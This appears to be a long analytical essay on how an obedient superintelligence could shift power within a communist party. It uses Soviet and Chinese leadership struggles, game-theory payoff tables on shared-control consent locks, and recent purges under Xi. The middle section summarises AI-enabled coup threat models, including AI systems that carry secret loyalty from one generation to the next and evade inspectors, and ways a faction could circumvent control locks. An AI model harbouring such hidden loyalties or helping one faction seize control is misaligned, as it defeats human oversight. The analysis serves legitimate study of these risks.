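Under the 2016 code, subordinates should resist a senior official who demands something that breaks party discipline or state law, and report him to higher levels, up to the party centre. A machine could follow this rule if the official were a minister or a theatre commander. But if he were a general secretary who spoke for the centre, the machine could report him only to his colleagues, whose authority he might deny.

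Human judges in the party's service do not read its rules neutrally either. The prosecutors in Xu's case had no article exactly covering disobedience of a martial law order, so they used a provision that let them charge him by analogy with another offence, which Xu identified as disobeying orders in wartime. He told the court that the comparison was forced, because in war the battle lines were clear. A machine trained on decisions like this would learn to stretch the rules when the leadership needed a particular result. One trained to read the rules literally might have found that Xu had committed no such offence, and party leaders would probably have called that a malfunction.

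In any serious dispute, a machine that followed the party's rulebook would become the party's judge. Unlike an ordinary court, it would also carry out its own rulings. The party could try to overrule it by amending the rulebook, but the machine would have to decide whether the right body had validly passed the amendment. The other rules would require less interpretation, though under a majority rule someone would still have to settle who was a member, and under a leader rule the machine would have to judge the whole balance of power.

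### What refusal was worth

Once an obedient superintelligence had recognised an order as the party's, it would not refuse as Xu did. Judged by what his refusal achieved, the loss would be small. The 38th Group Army entered Beijing under another commander and became notorious for shooting bystanders as well as people who resisted. Xu never tried to stop the unit. He told the court that it should carry out the order and that he was unwilling only as an individual.

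Still, his superiors learned before the troops moved that an experienced commander expected bloodshed. Torigian told The New York Times that Xu seemed to hope his concern would reach higher levels and slow martial law down. To keep his doubts from spreading, the leaders cut off his contact with the 38th's officers, and Wu suspects that they had summoned commanders individually to stop them from sharing their misgivings. The leaders also had to find another general at short notice. News of the refusal soon reached the students in the square.

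One refusal rarely stops an operation, and several independent refusals are unlikely. Suppose that ten commanders receive an order and each has a one in ten chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one refuses is about 65 per cent, so the ruler will probably get a warning. The chance that five or more refuse is only about one in 600. Refusal can stop him only if it spreads, which Deng's subordinates took care to prevent. If one obedient system replaced all ten commanders, the chance of a warning would fall to zero.

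Letting subordinates refuse orders is open to serious objections. The presiding judge told Xu that a soldier has a duty to obey orders, according to the Liberty Times, a Taiwanese newspaper. Torigian asks what would have happened if every commander had done as Xu did. An officer who is allowed to refuse an order to fire on a crowd could also refuse an order to return to barracks, which might endanger the people he was supposed to protect. Party leaders who remember Zhang Guotao's rival army would not see a general's independence as a safeguard.

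The Liberty Times article summarises a column by the Chinese journalist Chang Ping, who answers the judge with the Nuremberg principles, drawn from the trials of Nazi leaders. Under one of these principles, a person who follows a superior's order is still responsible under international law if a moral choice was possible. The principle depends on orders passing through people who could have chosen differently, but an order to an obedient machine might pass through nobody except the person who gave it.

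Developers could train the machine to refuse some orders, such as an order to fire on unarmed civilians. It would then obey the party only within limits, and someone would have to protect those limits from the party's leaders. Xu's superiors discovered his objection when he voiced it, and they could only criticise and replace him. A leader who controlled a machine's training could remove such an objection before he gave the order.

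A party would also have more reason to forbid refusal in a machine than in a general. Xu's defence lawyer called his conduct "passive non-execution" rather than obstruction of the troops, and the army could carry on without him. If a party had only one superintelligence and no longer had the officers to replace it, a refusal would leave the party unable to act.

Chang doubts that any general would refuse an order to attack Taiwan today, after years of purges under Xi. He expects resistance from ordinary soldiers who do not want to be cannon fodder, and from parents afraid of losing an only child. If he is right, a superintelligence that replaced only the generals would remove little resistance. If it also controlled the weapons, soldiers could no longer stop an attack by refusing to fight, because they would not be needed.

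## Factional struggle over the machine

Party leaders use soldiers and police against one another as well as against crowds. If a superintelligence did the work of those soldiers and police, rival factions would fight for control of it, including over its recognition rule.

### Factions in a party that forbids them

A faction is a group of party members who work together, outside the party's authorised meetings, to win posts or decisions. Leninist parties forbid such groups. In 1921 the Soviet party's Tenth Congress passed Lenin's resolution that members should discuss disputes only at party meetings, and not in groups with their own platforms. Article 3 of the current Chinese party constitution requires members to oppose factions.

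Leaders form alliances despite the ban on factions, but the ban gives them a reason to hide their alliances and a charge to bring against rivals. It is also hard to apply. In 1957, when members of the Soviet Central Committee accused the veteran leader Vyacheslav Molotov of belonging to a faction, he replied that his group had no platform and so could not be a faction. Anastas Mikoyan, who opposed the group, argued that it had no platform yet but had all the elements of one.

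Outsiders have to infer who belongs to a faction. In *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, a history of the power struggles after Stalin and Mao, Torigian (2022) discusses how historians do this from memoirs, interviews and official publications, while some political scientists collect data on the networks that connect leaders. Such data can mislead. In the spring of 1953, Lavrenty Beria, Georgy Malenkov and Nikita Khrushchev often walked together and agreed their positions before meetings, so anyone who tracked friendships in the Kremlin would have put them in one faction. By the end of June, Malenkov and Khrushchev had arranged Beria's arrest.

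Purges are weak evidence of factions too. Writing about General Xu's trial, Torigian warns that punishments in the Chinese party are only indirectly related to what the accused did, because they also send a political message. The winners usually name the losers' faction, and they have a motive to exaggerate how united it was.

### Beria's arrest, 1953

After Stalin died in March 1953, Malenkov became premier and Beria ran the interior ministry, which controlled the political police. Beria freed people whom Stalin's police had framed, banned torture and promoted local officials in the non-Russian republics. Torigian finds that Beria's colleagues mostly agreed with him. Khrushchev wrote a memorandum on Latvia similar to Beria's on Lithuania and Ukraine.

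Beria's colleagues feared his control of the police and its files. He had material that could have ruined Malenkov, and he knew about Khrushchev's part in mass repression in Ukraine. Malenkov and Khrushchev avoided talking at Malenkov's home because they thought Beria's men were listening, though they later learned that nobody had been.

Beria also ran the nuclear weapons programme. The physicist Andrei Sakharov was shocked to discover that Malenkov, the head of the government, had known nothing about the work on thermonuclear weapons. Pavel Sudoplatov, a senior officer under Beria, thought Beria was removed mainly because of the prestige he had gained from the bomb. The historian David Holloway reports some anxiety that Beria might use, or threaten to use, an atomic bomb in a coup.

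The plotters did not dare to put the matter to an ordinary vote. Khrushchev wrote that as soon as they raised it, Beria could have ordered his guards to arrest them. On 26 June, they hid army officers in a room next to the Presidium's meeting. At a signal, Marshal Georgy Zhukov and General Kirill Moskalenko led the officers in to seize Beria. At about midnight, 30 armed officers replaced the guards around the building. The army then moved Beria to an underground bunker where his own forces could not reach him, and stationed two tank divisions in Moscow.

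Nobody has found an official transcript of the meeting, and the participants' accounts conflict. Khrushchev mentioned a vote in only one of his two versions. Zhukov reportedly thought that some Presidium members mistook Beria's arrest for a military coup. The Central Committee learned of the arrest only afterwards. Party rules entitled a member to be present when the party judged his conduct, but the plotters kept Beria away, and a special court later sentenced him to death.

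There is no reliable evidence that Beria was planning to seize power. Molotov later said that Khrushchev had told him and other leaders that Beria was. Molotov called the claim foolish but admitted that they had believed it and "could not take a risk".

### Khrushchev's escape, 1957

By 1957 Khrushchev led the party and was increasingly making decisions without his colleagues. In May he criticised Molotov in front of intellectuals, many of whom were not party members. In June a majority of the Presidium, seven against four by Zhukov's count, tried to remove him. The seven disagreed about policy, and several had no serious objection to his, but they all complained that he would not share power.

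They had the votes, but Zhukov, now defence minister, and Ivan Serov, the head of the KGB, backed Khrushchev. Zhukov told the Presidium that the army would not support removing leaders. He said he had documents on the part Molotov, Malenkov and Lazar Kaganovich had played in Stalin's killings, and demanded a full meeting of the Central Committee. Military aircraft flew its members to Moscow. Serov and Marshal Ivan Konev led a group of them into the meeting, although the Presidium had repeatedly refused to let them in. Maksim Saburov, one of the seven, said that it was officers today and would be tanks tomorrow.

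At the Central Committee's meeting, Zhukov accused Molotov and Kaganovich of approving 38,679 executions. Kaganovich asked Khrushchev whether he had signed such papers himself in Ukraine. By two accounts, someone had already destroyed the documents that incriminated Khrushchev. The committee kept Khrushchev in his post and condemned his opponents as an "anti-party group".

Votes mattered more in 1957 than in 1953. The Central Committee ranked above the Presidium, and Khrushchev had friends there. Between 1953 and early 1956 he had replaced 45 of the 84 party secretaries who ran the main regions and republics. But Mikoyan thought the result depended on how the committee learned of the dispute. If the Presidium had presented Khrushchev's removal as a decision already made, he wrote, the committee would certainly have approved it. On his account, the army's intervention meant that the committee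 was asked to settle the dispute rather than approve a decision.

### The Gang of Four, 1976

Mao died on 9 September 1976, leaving Hua Guofeng as his chosen successor. Mao's widow Jiang Qing, Zhang Chunqiao, Yao Wenyuan and Wang Hongwen were the four leaders most closely tied to the Cultural Revolution, his violent campaign to remake the party and the country. According to the official history, the four were conspiring to take over. But Torigian finds that they often tried to get on with the older leaders, were not a close-knit faction by the end and had no programme beyond what they thought Mao wanted.

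The four had little standing of their own. None had made a major contribution to the party before it took power in 1949. When Zhang joined the Politburo Standing Committee, he asked his daughter which military unit he had created and which campaign he had fought. They also had secrets to protect. Zhang once sent a thousand people to search the public security ministry's archives, and they removed files on himself, Yao and Jiang. Because few soldiers would follow the four, they tried to build up a militia in Shanghai.

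Hua Guofeng could have asked the Central Committee to remove the Gang of Four, but they had many supporters there and he was not sure he would win. Instead, on 6 October 1976, the force that guarded the party's leaders arrested all four. The army was held in reserve, and the full Politburo did not vote. "I didn't expect you would be so fast," said Wang Hongwen, one of the four. Their allies in Shanghai prepared material on how Khrushchev had come to power, then gave in. The Central Committee approved the arrests nine months later.

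### Policy and votes, or standing and force

Older accounts describe these events as victories of reformers over conservatives or radicals. The Chinese party similarly tells its history as a "two-line struggle" between correct and incorrect policies. In the Democracy Paradox podcast episode *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is* (2023), Torigian said that people still believe this story because the Chinese tell it.

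Many political scientists explain power in dictatorships as a bargain. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith argue that a leader survives by reliably rewarding the people whose support he needs. Those people belong to what the two scholars call the selectorate, the larger group with a formal say in choosing the leader. In a communist state, this means the party's voting members. On this view, rivals compete by offering posts, money or popular policies, and the army and police enforce whatever the selectorate decides.

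Torigian disputes each part of this. He argues that personal standing and compromising material won more support than policy did. Contenders won by choosing which body would decide, or by acting before any body could. Soldiers and police could choose which of two competing orders to obey, so they did not simply carry out the result. He traces all this to weak institutions. He defines a strong institution as one with clear rules and an outside party that reliably enforces them, and Leninist parties have neither. Shih, in a review also titled *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, calls the book a major contribution to the study of authoritarian politics.

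The arrests of 1953 and 1976 strongly support Torigian, since neither followed a vote that could have gone the other way. The crisis of 1957 supports him less clearly, because Khrushchev's appointments had given Khrushchev allies in the Central Committee, which saved him, much as a bargaining theory would predict. Rules also restrained the winners somewhat. When Zhukov offered to arrest Khrushchev's opponents, another leader, Mikhail Suslov, asked what crime they could be accused of, and Khrushchev let the Central Committee defeat them instead.

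One objection is that Stalin and Mao had spent decades breaking their parties' rules, so the years after their deaths may show those rules at their weakest. Torigian thinks these were the best moments for rules to take hold, because the surviving leaders had just learned how dangerous one-man rule could be. Both points may be right, since people can badly want rules that nobody can yet enforce. Torigian also studies crises, and no crisis occurs if a leader keeps his allies content with posts and favours. His evidence is therefore better for judging how open struggles end than how often bargaining prevents them.

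### Force, surveillance and secrets in one system

In 1953 no single Soviet leader controlled every instrument of power. Beria controlled the police, the files and the nuclear programme, but his colleagues could call on the army. In 1957 the seven Presidium members who tried to remove Khrushchev had a majority but did not control the army or the KGB. If a superintelligence had done the work of all these organisations, whoever gained control of it first would not have had to fear intervention by Zhukov and the army.

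A leader's personal prestige would probably matter less. Zhukov had influence because officers respected him, but his war record would not affect an obedient machine unless its designers had built it to follow the leader with the most prestige. A leader would still need the respect of the engineers and guards who could give him access to the system.

A superintelligence that had read every archive and message could probably find compromising material on any leader in minutes. Most of the Soviet leaders of 1957 had taken part in Stalin's repressions, so Khrushchev's side gained a great deal by choosing which files to open. A superintelligence could also forge a document on its commander's orders. If everyone knew that, the Central Committee might no longer believe a genuine document, but a faction that already controlled the machine would have less need to convince anyone.

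Beria's fate suggests that the struggle could begin before the superintelligence was finished. His colleagues feared a man who ran a secret weapons programme and told them little about it. The official in charge of building a superintelligence would be in the same position, whatever he intended, and his rivals would have reason to remove him before it worked.

### A game with two factions

A simple game shows why neither faction might feel able to wait. Suppose two equally strong factions share control of a superintelligence. Each can wait, which leaves the arrangement alone, or try to seize the machine. The numbers below are invented to illustrate how good each outcome is for a faction, with and without a rule that the machine acts only if both factions consent.

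| What the factions do | No consent rule | Both must consent |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 50 each | 50 each |
| One seizes alone | 90 for the seizer, 0 for the rival | 40 each |
| Both seize | 30 each | 30 each |

Without the rule, the factions face a prisoner's dilemma. A faction that expects its rival to wait gets 90 by seizing and 50 by waiting. If it expects its rival to seize, it gets 30 by seizing and 0 by waiting. Seizing is better in both cases, so both factions seize and get 30 each, although each would have received 50 if both had waited.

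Beria seems to have been astonished by his arrest, and the Gang of Four had hoped to share power with Hua. Both did roughly what counts as waiting in the game, and both lost power. Two cases are weak evidence, especially since historians have fewer records of quarrels in which both sides waited.

In ordinary politics, the fear of revenge can make factions more patient. A defeated leader may return to office, as Deng Xiaoping did in 1973 and again in 1977. A faction that had seized a superintelligence could make sure its rivals never returned, so it would have less reason to fear them.

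The consent rule makes waiting the better choice whatever a faction's rival does. A faction that seizes the building or the credentials still cannot use the machine without its rival's agreement, and an attempt by one side causes a crisis that leaves both with 40. If its rival waits, a faction gets 50 by waiting and 40 by seizing. If its rival seizes, it gets 40 by waiting and 30 by seizing too.

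Under this rule, the factions don't have to trust each other as long as both trust the lock. Suppose there is a chance f that the lock fails and a faction acting alone gets the machine. Trying to seize it is then worth 90f + 40(1 − f), or 40 + 50f. This exceeds the 50 from waiting when f is above 0.2, so with these numbers the lock must work at least four times in five. A faction that had secretly found a way around the lock would expect 90 instead of 50, and would seize the machine at once.

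### Would the factions agree, and would it last?

If neither faction knew which of them could seize the machine first, both should want the consent rule, because it gives them 50 each instead of 30. A faction that expected to be first might reject it. Suppose that, without the rule, one faction or the other is certain to take the machine before its rival can respond. A faction that puts its own chance of being first at s then expects a payoff of 90 × s, which is more than 50 if s is above about 56 per cent. Two overconfident factions could therefore both reject the rule. They would be most likely to accept it early, before either had its own people in charge of the project.

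The Soviet leaders agreed to share power after Stalin's death. When Chinese officials asked a visiting Soviet delegation in 1954 who their top leader was, the delegation answered "collective leadership". After removing Beria, the Presidium also tried to bring the political police under shared control. In February 1954 it set up the KGB as a committee instead of a ministry. Kaganovich said a committee was a department of the party, which would give the party more control over it.

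The arrangement lasted about three years. Serov addressed his reports to the Central Committee, but in practice they went first to Khrushchev as its first secretary. Shortly before the crisis of 1957, the premier, Nikolai Bulganin, summoned Serov and demanded to know why Serov had not informed him of some minor matter. Serov replied that he was following a formal decision of the Presidium. When the seven moved against Khrushchev, they demanded, among other things, that the KGB answer to the whole Presidium, but they needed the KGB to enforce this and Khrushchev already controlled it.

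Torigian's definition of a strong institution requires an outside enforcer, which the Soviet party never had. A superintelligence that refused to act without two credentials would enforce the agreement itself, and no faction could win its support with promotions. This is the best reason to think that shared control could succeed where collective leadership failed.

A party that bans factions cannot openly name two of them as joint commanders. It would have to give the credentials to two offices, such as the general secretary and the head of the discipline commission, and a faction that filled both offices would have both credentials. A rule written for two factions would not protect a third that emerged later. The party would also have to accept that the machine might do nothing while its leaders disagreed, and Stalin dropped a similar requirement, a second signature on military orders, when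 he wanted his army to fight better.

A faction could also obtain consent by force. In one account, by Malenkov's assistant, three members of the Presidium opposed Beria's arrest until the officers came in, and then everyone was in favour. A superintelligence that only counted credentials would have accepted that vote. To prevent this, each credential-holder would need guards who did not depend on the machine and whom the other faction could not command.

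Shared control would therefore be most likely to last between factions of roughly equal strength, each able to choose and protect its own credential-holder.

### Watching for plots

A party might hope to end factional struggle by having the superintelligence monitor its leaders, since plotters have to talk to one another. Khrushchev recruited allies against Beria one at a time, and when he visited Kliment Voroshilov, he dropped the subject because Voroshilov began by loudly praising Beria. By Khrushchev's account, Kaganovich asked who else was involved before agreeing, though Kaganovich denied this. A machine that monitored their conversations could have discovered the plot early. If the leaders had known they were being monitored, they might never have started it.

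The party would still have to decide who received the warnings. If they had gone to the whole Presidium in 1957, seven of the eleven recipients would have been plotters. If they had gone only to Khrushchev, he would have learned about every move against him, while his colleagues would have learned nothing about his plans.

A machine assigned to report plots within the party would need a definition of a plot. Lenin's rule against private groups would cover Beria, Malenkov and Khrushchev agreeing their positions before a meeting, as members of most committees do. If the machine applied that rule strictly, it would report almost every leader, and under a looser rule it would have to guess which conversations were dangerous. China's Politburo has 23 members, who form 253 possible pairs. If each pair had one private conversation a day and the machine wrongly flagged one conversation in a thousand,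 it would raise nearly two false alarms a week. A superintelligence might make far fewer mistakes of fact, but the party would still have to decide how much private agreement to allow.

A false warning of a coup could start a fight between factions. In 1953 an unproven claim that Beria was preparing a coup helped persuade his colleagues to strike first. A warning from a superintelligence would be more believable than one from Khrushchev, and a faction that received it might have only minutes to respond. A reliable consent rule would reduce the danger, because each faction would know that its rival could not use the machine alone.

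Surveillance would also do little against someone who needed no accomplices, such as an official who already had every credential the system required. Leaders who could no longer plot safely could still compete for the post that received the machine's reports.

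## How one leader could come to dominate

A communist leader who defeats his rivals still depends on other people. Khrushchev beat his opponents in 1957, but in 1964 his colleagues removed him, and neither the army nor the KGB came to his aid. With an obedient superintelligence he might have needed neither. The argument that such a machine would let one leader dominate has four steps:

1. A ruler needs many people to fight for him, run the country and tell him what is happening in it.
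2. Those people can withhold their help or rebel, so he has to share power with them.
3. An obedient superintelligence could do their work.
4. A ruler who commanded one would therefore no longer have to share power.

The outcome would be leader dominance, in which one person controls appointments, force and decisions, so his colleagues can no longer restrain or remove him. He might still share power and consult them, out of conviction or because he valued their advice, but they could no longer insist on it.

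### The price of an ally

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik explains why dictators share power. A dictator governs with allies whose support he needs, and no court or other outside authority can enforce the bargain between them. The allies' only real protection is the threat to overthrow him. He is tempted to take more than his share, usually in steps they cannot see clearly. A coup is dangerous, so they tend to let doubtful cases pass. If they let enough of these pass, he becomes too strong for any revolt to succeed. Svolik calls this an established autocracy, and his main example is Stalin. In the mid-1920s Stalin was one of several Soviet leaders, and by the late 1930s he could have any of the others shot.

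A simplified example shows what the threat of revolt is worth. An ally stays loyal only if

s ≥ p × V

where s is his share of the benefits of power, p the chance that his revolt would succeed and V the prize if it did. Suppose the benefits of ruling come to 100. An ally who overthrew the ruler would end up with 60, because he would lose the rest in the fighting or pay it to his own supporters. If his chance of success is 0.3, the ruler must give him 18. If it is 0.01, he need get only 0.6. The table assumes that the ruler has three such allies and that each could revolt alone.

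| Ally's chance of success | Share that keeps one ally loyal | Left for the ruler |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 18 | 46 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 82 |
| 0.01 | 0.6 | 98.2 |

Fear further reduces what a ruler must give allies to keep them loyal. If a failed revolt would leave the ally 20 worse off, through prison or the loss of his property, a revolt with a 0.3 chance of success is worth only 4 to him instead of 18. At a chance of 0.01, he should expect to lose 19.2 by rebelling, so he would stay loyal even to a ruler who gave him nothing and took much of what he had.

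An ally's chance of overthrowing the leader depends mostly on who would follow him. If a superintelligence did the soldiers' work and obeyed only the general secretary, a defence minister who rebelled would have nobody to lead. The minister's share of power would shrink even if the general secretary bore him no ill will.

### Three ways to stop needing people

Forethought's 2025 analysis of AI-enabled coups starts from the technology and reaches a similar conclusion. Forethought observes that even dictators rely on others today, which spreads power through society. It identifies three ways advanced AI could concentrate power instead.

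The first is singular loyalty, in which AI systems openly obey a head of state. If these systems replaced soldiers and officials, strikes or civil disobedience might have little effect. Forethought adds that he could then replace even the people who had helped him take power. Members of a Standing Committee majority who voted to give the general secretary sole command would therefore be taking a large risk, since he would not need their votes again.

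A secret loyalty could spread from one generation of AI to the next. In Forethought's example, the head of an AI company first replaces his staff with AI systems that obey him. He tells them to make their successors secretly loyal to him, and those successors do the same, until one of these systems runs military equipment. No other human needs to know. In a party-run project, the official in charge of the laboratory could use the same method. An inspector who examined only the newest system would not find out where its loyalty came from.

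A leader could also gain exclusive access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. Forethought estimates that one project could be running between one and ten billion copies by 2030, each working about five times as many hours as a human employee. The estimate assumes that AI will by then use computation as efficiently as the human brain, which is far from certain. But a leader could gain an advantage over six colleagues with fewer copies. If he could question the system freely while they received only its written summaries, he would learn which of them were wavering without their knowing what he had asked.

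Forethought designed its remedies for democracies, though it suggests many of the principles apply more widely. It recommends that legislatures oversee AI projects and that governments buy from several independent suppliers. It also recommends rules to stop any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup, but in China one person already has final authority over the human army.

The word "coup" also fits a one-party state less well than a democracy. A president who seizes power in a democracy takes it from courts, voters and a legislature, and people would probably notice. A general secretary already has most of the power in the country, so he would be taking only his colleagues' remaining ability to remove him, and they might not find out until they tried to remove him.

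### China from 2018 to 2026

China's ruling party has moved some way towards leader dominance without a superintelligence. In March 2018 the legislature voted by 2,958 to two, with three abstentions, to remove the limit of two consecutive presidential terms from the state constitution. The president has few powers, and the posts of general secretary and chairman of the Central Military Commission never had a written limit. But Svolik's theory implies that the presidential limit still helped the leader's allies detect a grab for power. Allies often cannot tell whether a reorganisation is one, but they can easily tell whether a president has stayed for a third term, and removing the limit took away that signal.

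The removals of senior officers began in 2023, when Xi Jinping chaired a seven-member Central Military Commission that had taken office the year before. The party expelled one member, the former defence minister Li Shangfu, in 2024. In October 2025 it expelled nine senior generals at once, including the commission's vice-chairman He Weidong and its head of political work, Miao Hua, which left four members. According to CNA's *China names new Central Military Commission vice chair*, this was the largest single purge of senior officers since China's reform era began. In January 2026 the investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli reduced the commission to Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who had previously run its anti-corruption work.

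In May 2026, a military court gave Li and another former defence minister, Wei Fenghe, suspended death sentences. It convicted both of taking bribes and Li of also paying them, according to Infobae's *Sigue la purga de Xi Jinping en China* (2026).

The Central Committee met from 26 to 29 October 2026 for its fifth plenum, or full meeting. The CPC Central Committee's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) records that 162 full members and 117 alternates attended, or 74 per cent of the 376 whom the party congress elected in 2022. The analyst Neil Thomas calculated that this was the lowest attendance rate since Mao's time, according to NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026). Not all the absentees had lost their posts. ABC Color's *China eleva al Politburó al único militar que permanece junto a Xi* (2026) reports that the meeting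 confirmed 33 expulsions, and warns against treating the number of absentees as the number of people under investigation.

The meeting promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo, which no longer had a military member. Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?* cites Thomas as saying that nobody had joined the Politburo outside a party congress since 1994. The meeting announced no new members for the military commission. Xi had promoted two officers to full general in July. AP's *China's military promotes 2 new generals after anti-corruption purge thins ranks* (2026) says they might be in line for seats, but that a new commission is not expected until the autumn of 2027, when the current one's term ends.

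The removals have continued since the plenum and extend beyond the army. On 24 November the party announced an investigation of Chen Jining, its secretary in Shanghai. According to Tuổi Trẻ's *Vì sao Trung Quốc điều tra Bí thư Thượng Hải?*, he is the fourth of the 2022 Politburo's 24 members to face investigation or discipline.

### Strength, distrust or a broken bargain

These events could mean that Xi is very strong. Five of the six officers who joined his commission in 2022 have been removed, including Zhang Youxia, China's most senior soldier, whom many observers had considered a close ally. No unit is known to have defended them, and the Central Committee then confirmed the removals.

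The removals could equally mean that Xi trusts almost nobody. He led the party when it chose the 2022 commission, so he was largely removing men whose rise he had approved. He has also been slow to replace them. The South China Morning Post reported in August that as many as 20 key military posts had changed hands, often without announcement. CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* independently confirmed the appointments of eight of the 15 officers the newspaper named, and not all eight appointments were permanent. Nathan Attrill of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told CNA that the army was restoring continuity of command faster than Xi was regaining confidence in its officers. In a speech the party published in October, Xi complained that officials failed to carry out some directives or carried them out wrongly.

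Many scholars have assumed that the party and the army have a tacit bargain, which they call conditional compliance, in which the party leaves the army some autonomy in military matters and the army gives the party its political loyalty. Saunders thinks the purges of senior leaders show that Xi has intervened decisively in military matters, and that the bargain may no longer hold. He considers four ways for Xi to tighten control but doubts that any will solve the problem, which may be unsolvable. He thinks Xi will most likely promote younger generals, who might be more honest and compliant, and strengthen political work and monitoring.

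The official explanation is corruption, and the two ministers' convictions may well be sound. But corruption does not explain the timing, and officials have also accused Zhang Youxia of disloyalty and of forming factions.

A leader can be strong enough to dismiss any general and still be unable to find one he trusts. Saunders' account adds that the generals may have lost autonomy, which in terms of Svolik's theory was the army's share of power. Xi seems to have cut that share, and no revolt followed, which suggests that the officers' chance of success was already small. They may also have wanted to resist but been unable to organise, or many may have been glad to see corrupt superiors go.

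Xi still needs generals. He can run a commission of two, but somebody has to command the theatres, the air force and the missile brigades, and each new appointee could disappoint him as the last one did. UA.News' *Zhang Shengmin joins Chinese Communist Party Politburo*, relaying The Japan Times, reports that Zhang may play a key part in vetting candidates for the high command, so Xi's choice of generals may depend on one general's judgment. A leader in this position would have an unusually strong reason to want an obedient superintelligence, whether he dismissed his officers out of confidence or fear.

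### Who would keep the machine running

A leader who commanded an obedient superintelligence would still depend on some people. The system could replace planners, analysts and clerks fairly directly, but replacing infantry, prison guards and electricians would also require robots. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate and that mass production could bring this below $1, but it acknowledges that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task.

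For some years, a ruler might have a machine that could plan a crackdown perfectly, but he would still need human soldiers to carry it out. Better information and planning would reduce his allies' chance of a successful revolt, though perhaps only from 0.3 to 0.1, and he would still owe each ally 6.

The ruler would also have to satisfy the engineers who could redirect the machine, and the same arithmetic applies to them. Suppose ten engineers each have a one in ten chance of turning it to their own use, with the same prize of 60. Each needs a share of 6, so together they need 60, more than the 54 that the three original allies received. If the ruler can restrict the dangerous access to two engineers, the total falls to 12. Whether the machine frees him from relying on others therefore depends on how few people can redirect it.

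Technicians who replace failed chips or run the power stations have a weaker bargaining position because they can stop the superintelligence but not use it. A strike could win them better pay or the release of a colleague, but nothing comparable to ruling the country. Their leverage would be greatest in the early years, before the ruler had stockpiled spare parts, trained substitutes or built robots to do the work. The need for human maintenance is therefore a good reason to expect one leader's dominance to come slowly, but not to rule it out.

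### Could colleagues act in time?

An ally who foresees this has a reason to rebel early. While his chance of success is 0.3, a revolt is worth 18 to him. Once the machine is working, the ruler needs to give him only 0.6. To make waiting worthwhile, the ruler would have to pay him another 17.4 in advance, but could confiscate the money as soon as the machine was working. Even if the ruler sincerely promises to keep sharing power, the ally has no way to hold him to it.

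In practice, an ally may not know when to act against the ruler. The ruler would probably introduce the system in stages, using it first to summarise reports, then to manage supplies, then to assess officers for promotion. Each stage would have a respectable purpose, and colleagues who objected might seem to be holding China back in a race with the United States. The allies Svolik describes find this kind of gradual, ambiguous change hard to resist.

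The purge of the Central Military Commission followed a similar course. The five officers lost their posts over more than two years, on separate charges, and some of their colleagues benefited. Zhang Shengmin, for example, became vice-chairman because He Weidong had been removed. Someone who expects to gain from a removal, or to survive it, has little reason to side with the person being removed. By the time the pattern was obvious, the commission no longer had a majority that could oppose the chairman.

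Colleagues have sometimes stopped a rival from becoming dominant, as Beria's did when they arrested him less than four months after Stalin's death. But they were roughly his equals, they had the army's help, and nobody controlled their meetings. Colleagues of China's general secretary would find this harder. Regulations that the Politburo approved in 2020 let him set the agenda for meetings of the Politburo and its Standing Committee, according to HK01's report on the Central Committee's work regulations. Colleagues who wanted to discuss limits on his use of a superintelligence would have to ask him to put the item on the agenda, or meet privately and risk a charge of factionalism.

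The Chinese Communist Party will next renew its leading bodies at the party congress due in the second half of 2027. Xi Jinping, who is 73, has no visible successor, and observers widely expect him to take a fourth term. The congress would be an obvious occasion for the party to settle who would command a superintelligence before anyone has one, but it is doubtful that the party would dare to do so.

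### What the party decided about its leaders

A party might avoid the need for a revolt by setting limits on its leader beforehand. The October 2026 plenum adopted a long decision on party discipline that addresses such limits, at least for lower officials. Xinhua published it on 1 November as *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2026).

The decision reaffirms collective leadership and requires collective discussion of all major questions, on the principles of "collective leadership, democratic centralism, individual consultation and decision by meetings", according to a passage quoted in HK01's analysis of the decision (2026). Much of the decision's detail concerns the "number one", the party's term for the top official of any organisation, from a county to a ministry. A report on the decision in Singapore's Lianhe Zaobao (2026) lists the main rules. The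 number one must speak last at meetings, so that others do not simply repeat his opinion. He may not announce a position on a matter that the group should study together, replace the group's decision with his own view, change the decision afterwards, or have each level below him uphold his personal authority.

Yet the Chinese text of the decision, which HK01 reprinted, also repeats the party constitution's demand that members uphold Xi's position as the core. A provincial secretary who demanded the same for himself in his province would break the rules.

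The decision relies on higher levels of the party to enforce it. Colleagues who find a serious problem with their number one should report it to the party organisation above, and discipline inspectors must report on him to their own superiors at least every six months. The Central Committee's earlier 2021 opinions on supervising top officials acknowledged that oversight of number ones was still a weak link, and quoted Xi's view that supervision from above works best. That can work for a governor or a minister, but the general secretary has only the Central Committee above him, and it rarely meets.

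A colleague who wanted to restrain Xi could still quote the text, which says that no individual may stand above the organisation and that strictness must begin with the party centre. It does not expressly exempt him. The party also followed collective procedures in preparing it. Xi's published explanation of the decision describes wide consultation, three discussions in the Standing Committee and two in the Politburo. But Xi led the drafting group, with three other members of the Standing Committee as his deputies, so four of the committee's seven members had helped to write the draft before the committee examined it. A senior party official credited Xi with a "decisive role", according to Xinhua's *Xi plays decisive role in drafting CPC leadership's resolution* (2026).

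Commentators have mostly read the rules as an attack on local bosses. HK01's analysis describes the emphasis on democracy inside the party as unusual for the past decade or so, and links it to corruption among top officials. Hung Yao-nan of Tamkang University in Taiwan told Lianhe Zaobao that the rules target officials who turn the area they govern into private territory.

Later rules support that reading. On 15 November the party published revised regulations for its 3,202 local committees, the first revision in a decade. Pressian, a South Korean news site, describes them as centralising power while constraining local leaders. IANS's *China revises rules for local leadership* reports that local secretaries must speak after the other members and can be held responsible for life for serious errors of decision, while members who voiced opposition may escape blame. A superintelligence that enforced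 these rules literally would protect local committees from their secretaries, but it would also make it very hard for any secretary to build a base from which to challenge the general secretary.

Tuổi Trẻ reports that the party issued or revised 2,674 internal regulations, or 79 per cent of those in force, between the congress of late 2012, when Xi took over, and June 2026. Telling a machine to obey the party's rules would therefore largely mean telling it to obey rules made or revised under his leadership.

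### A limit the leader could not repeal

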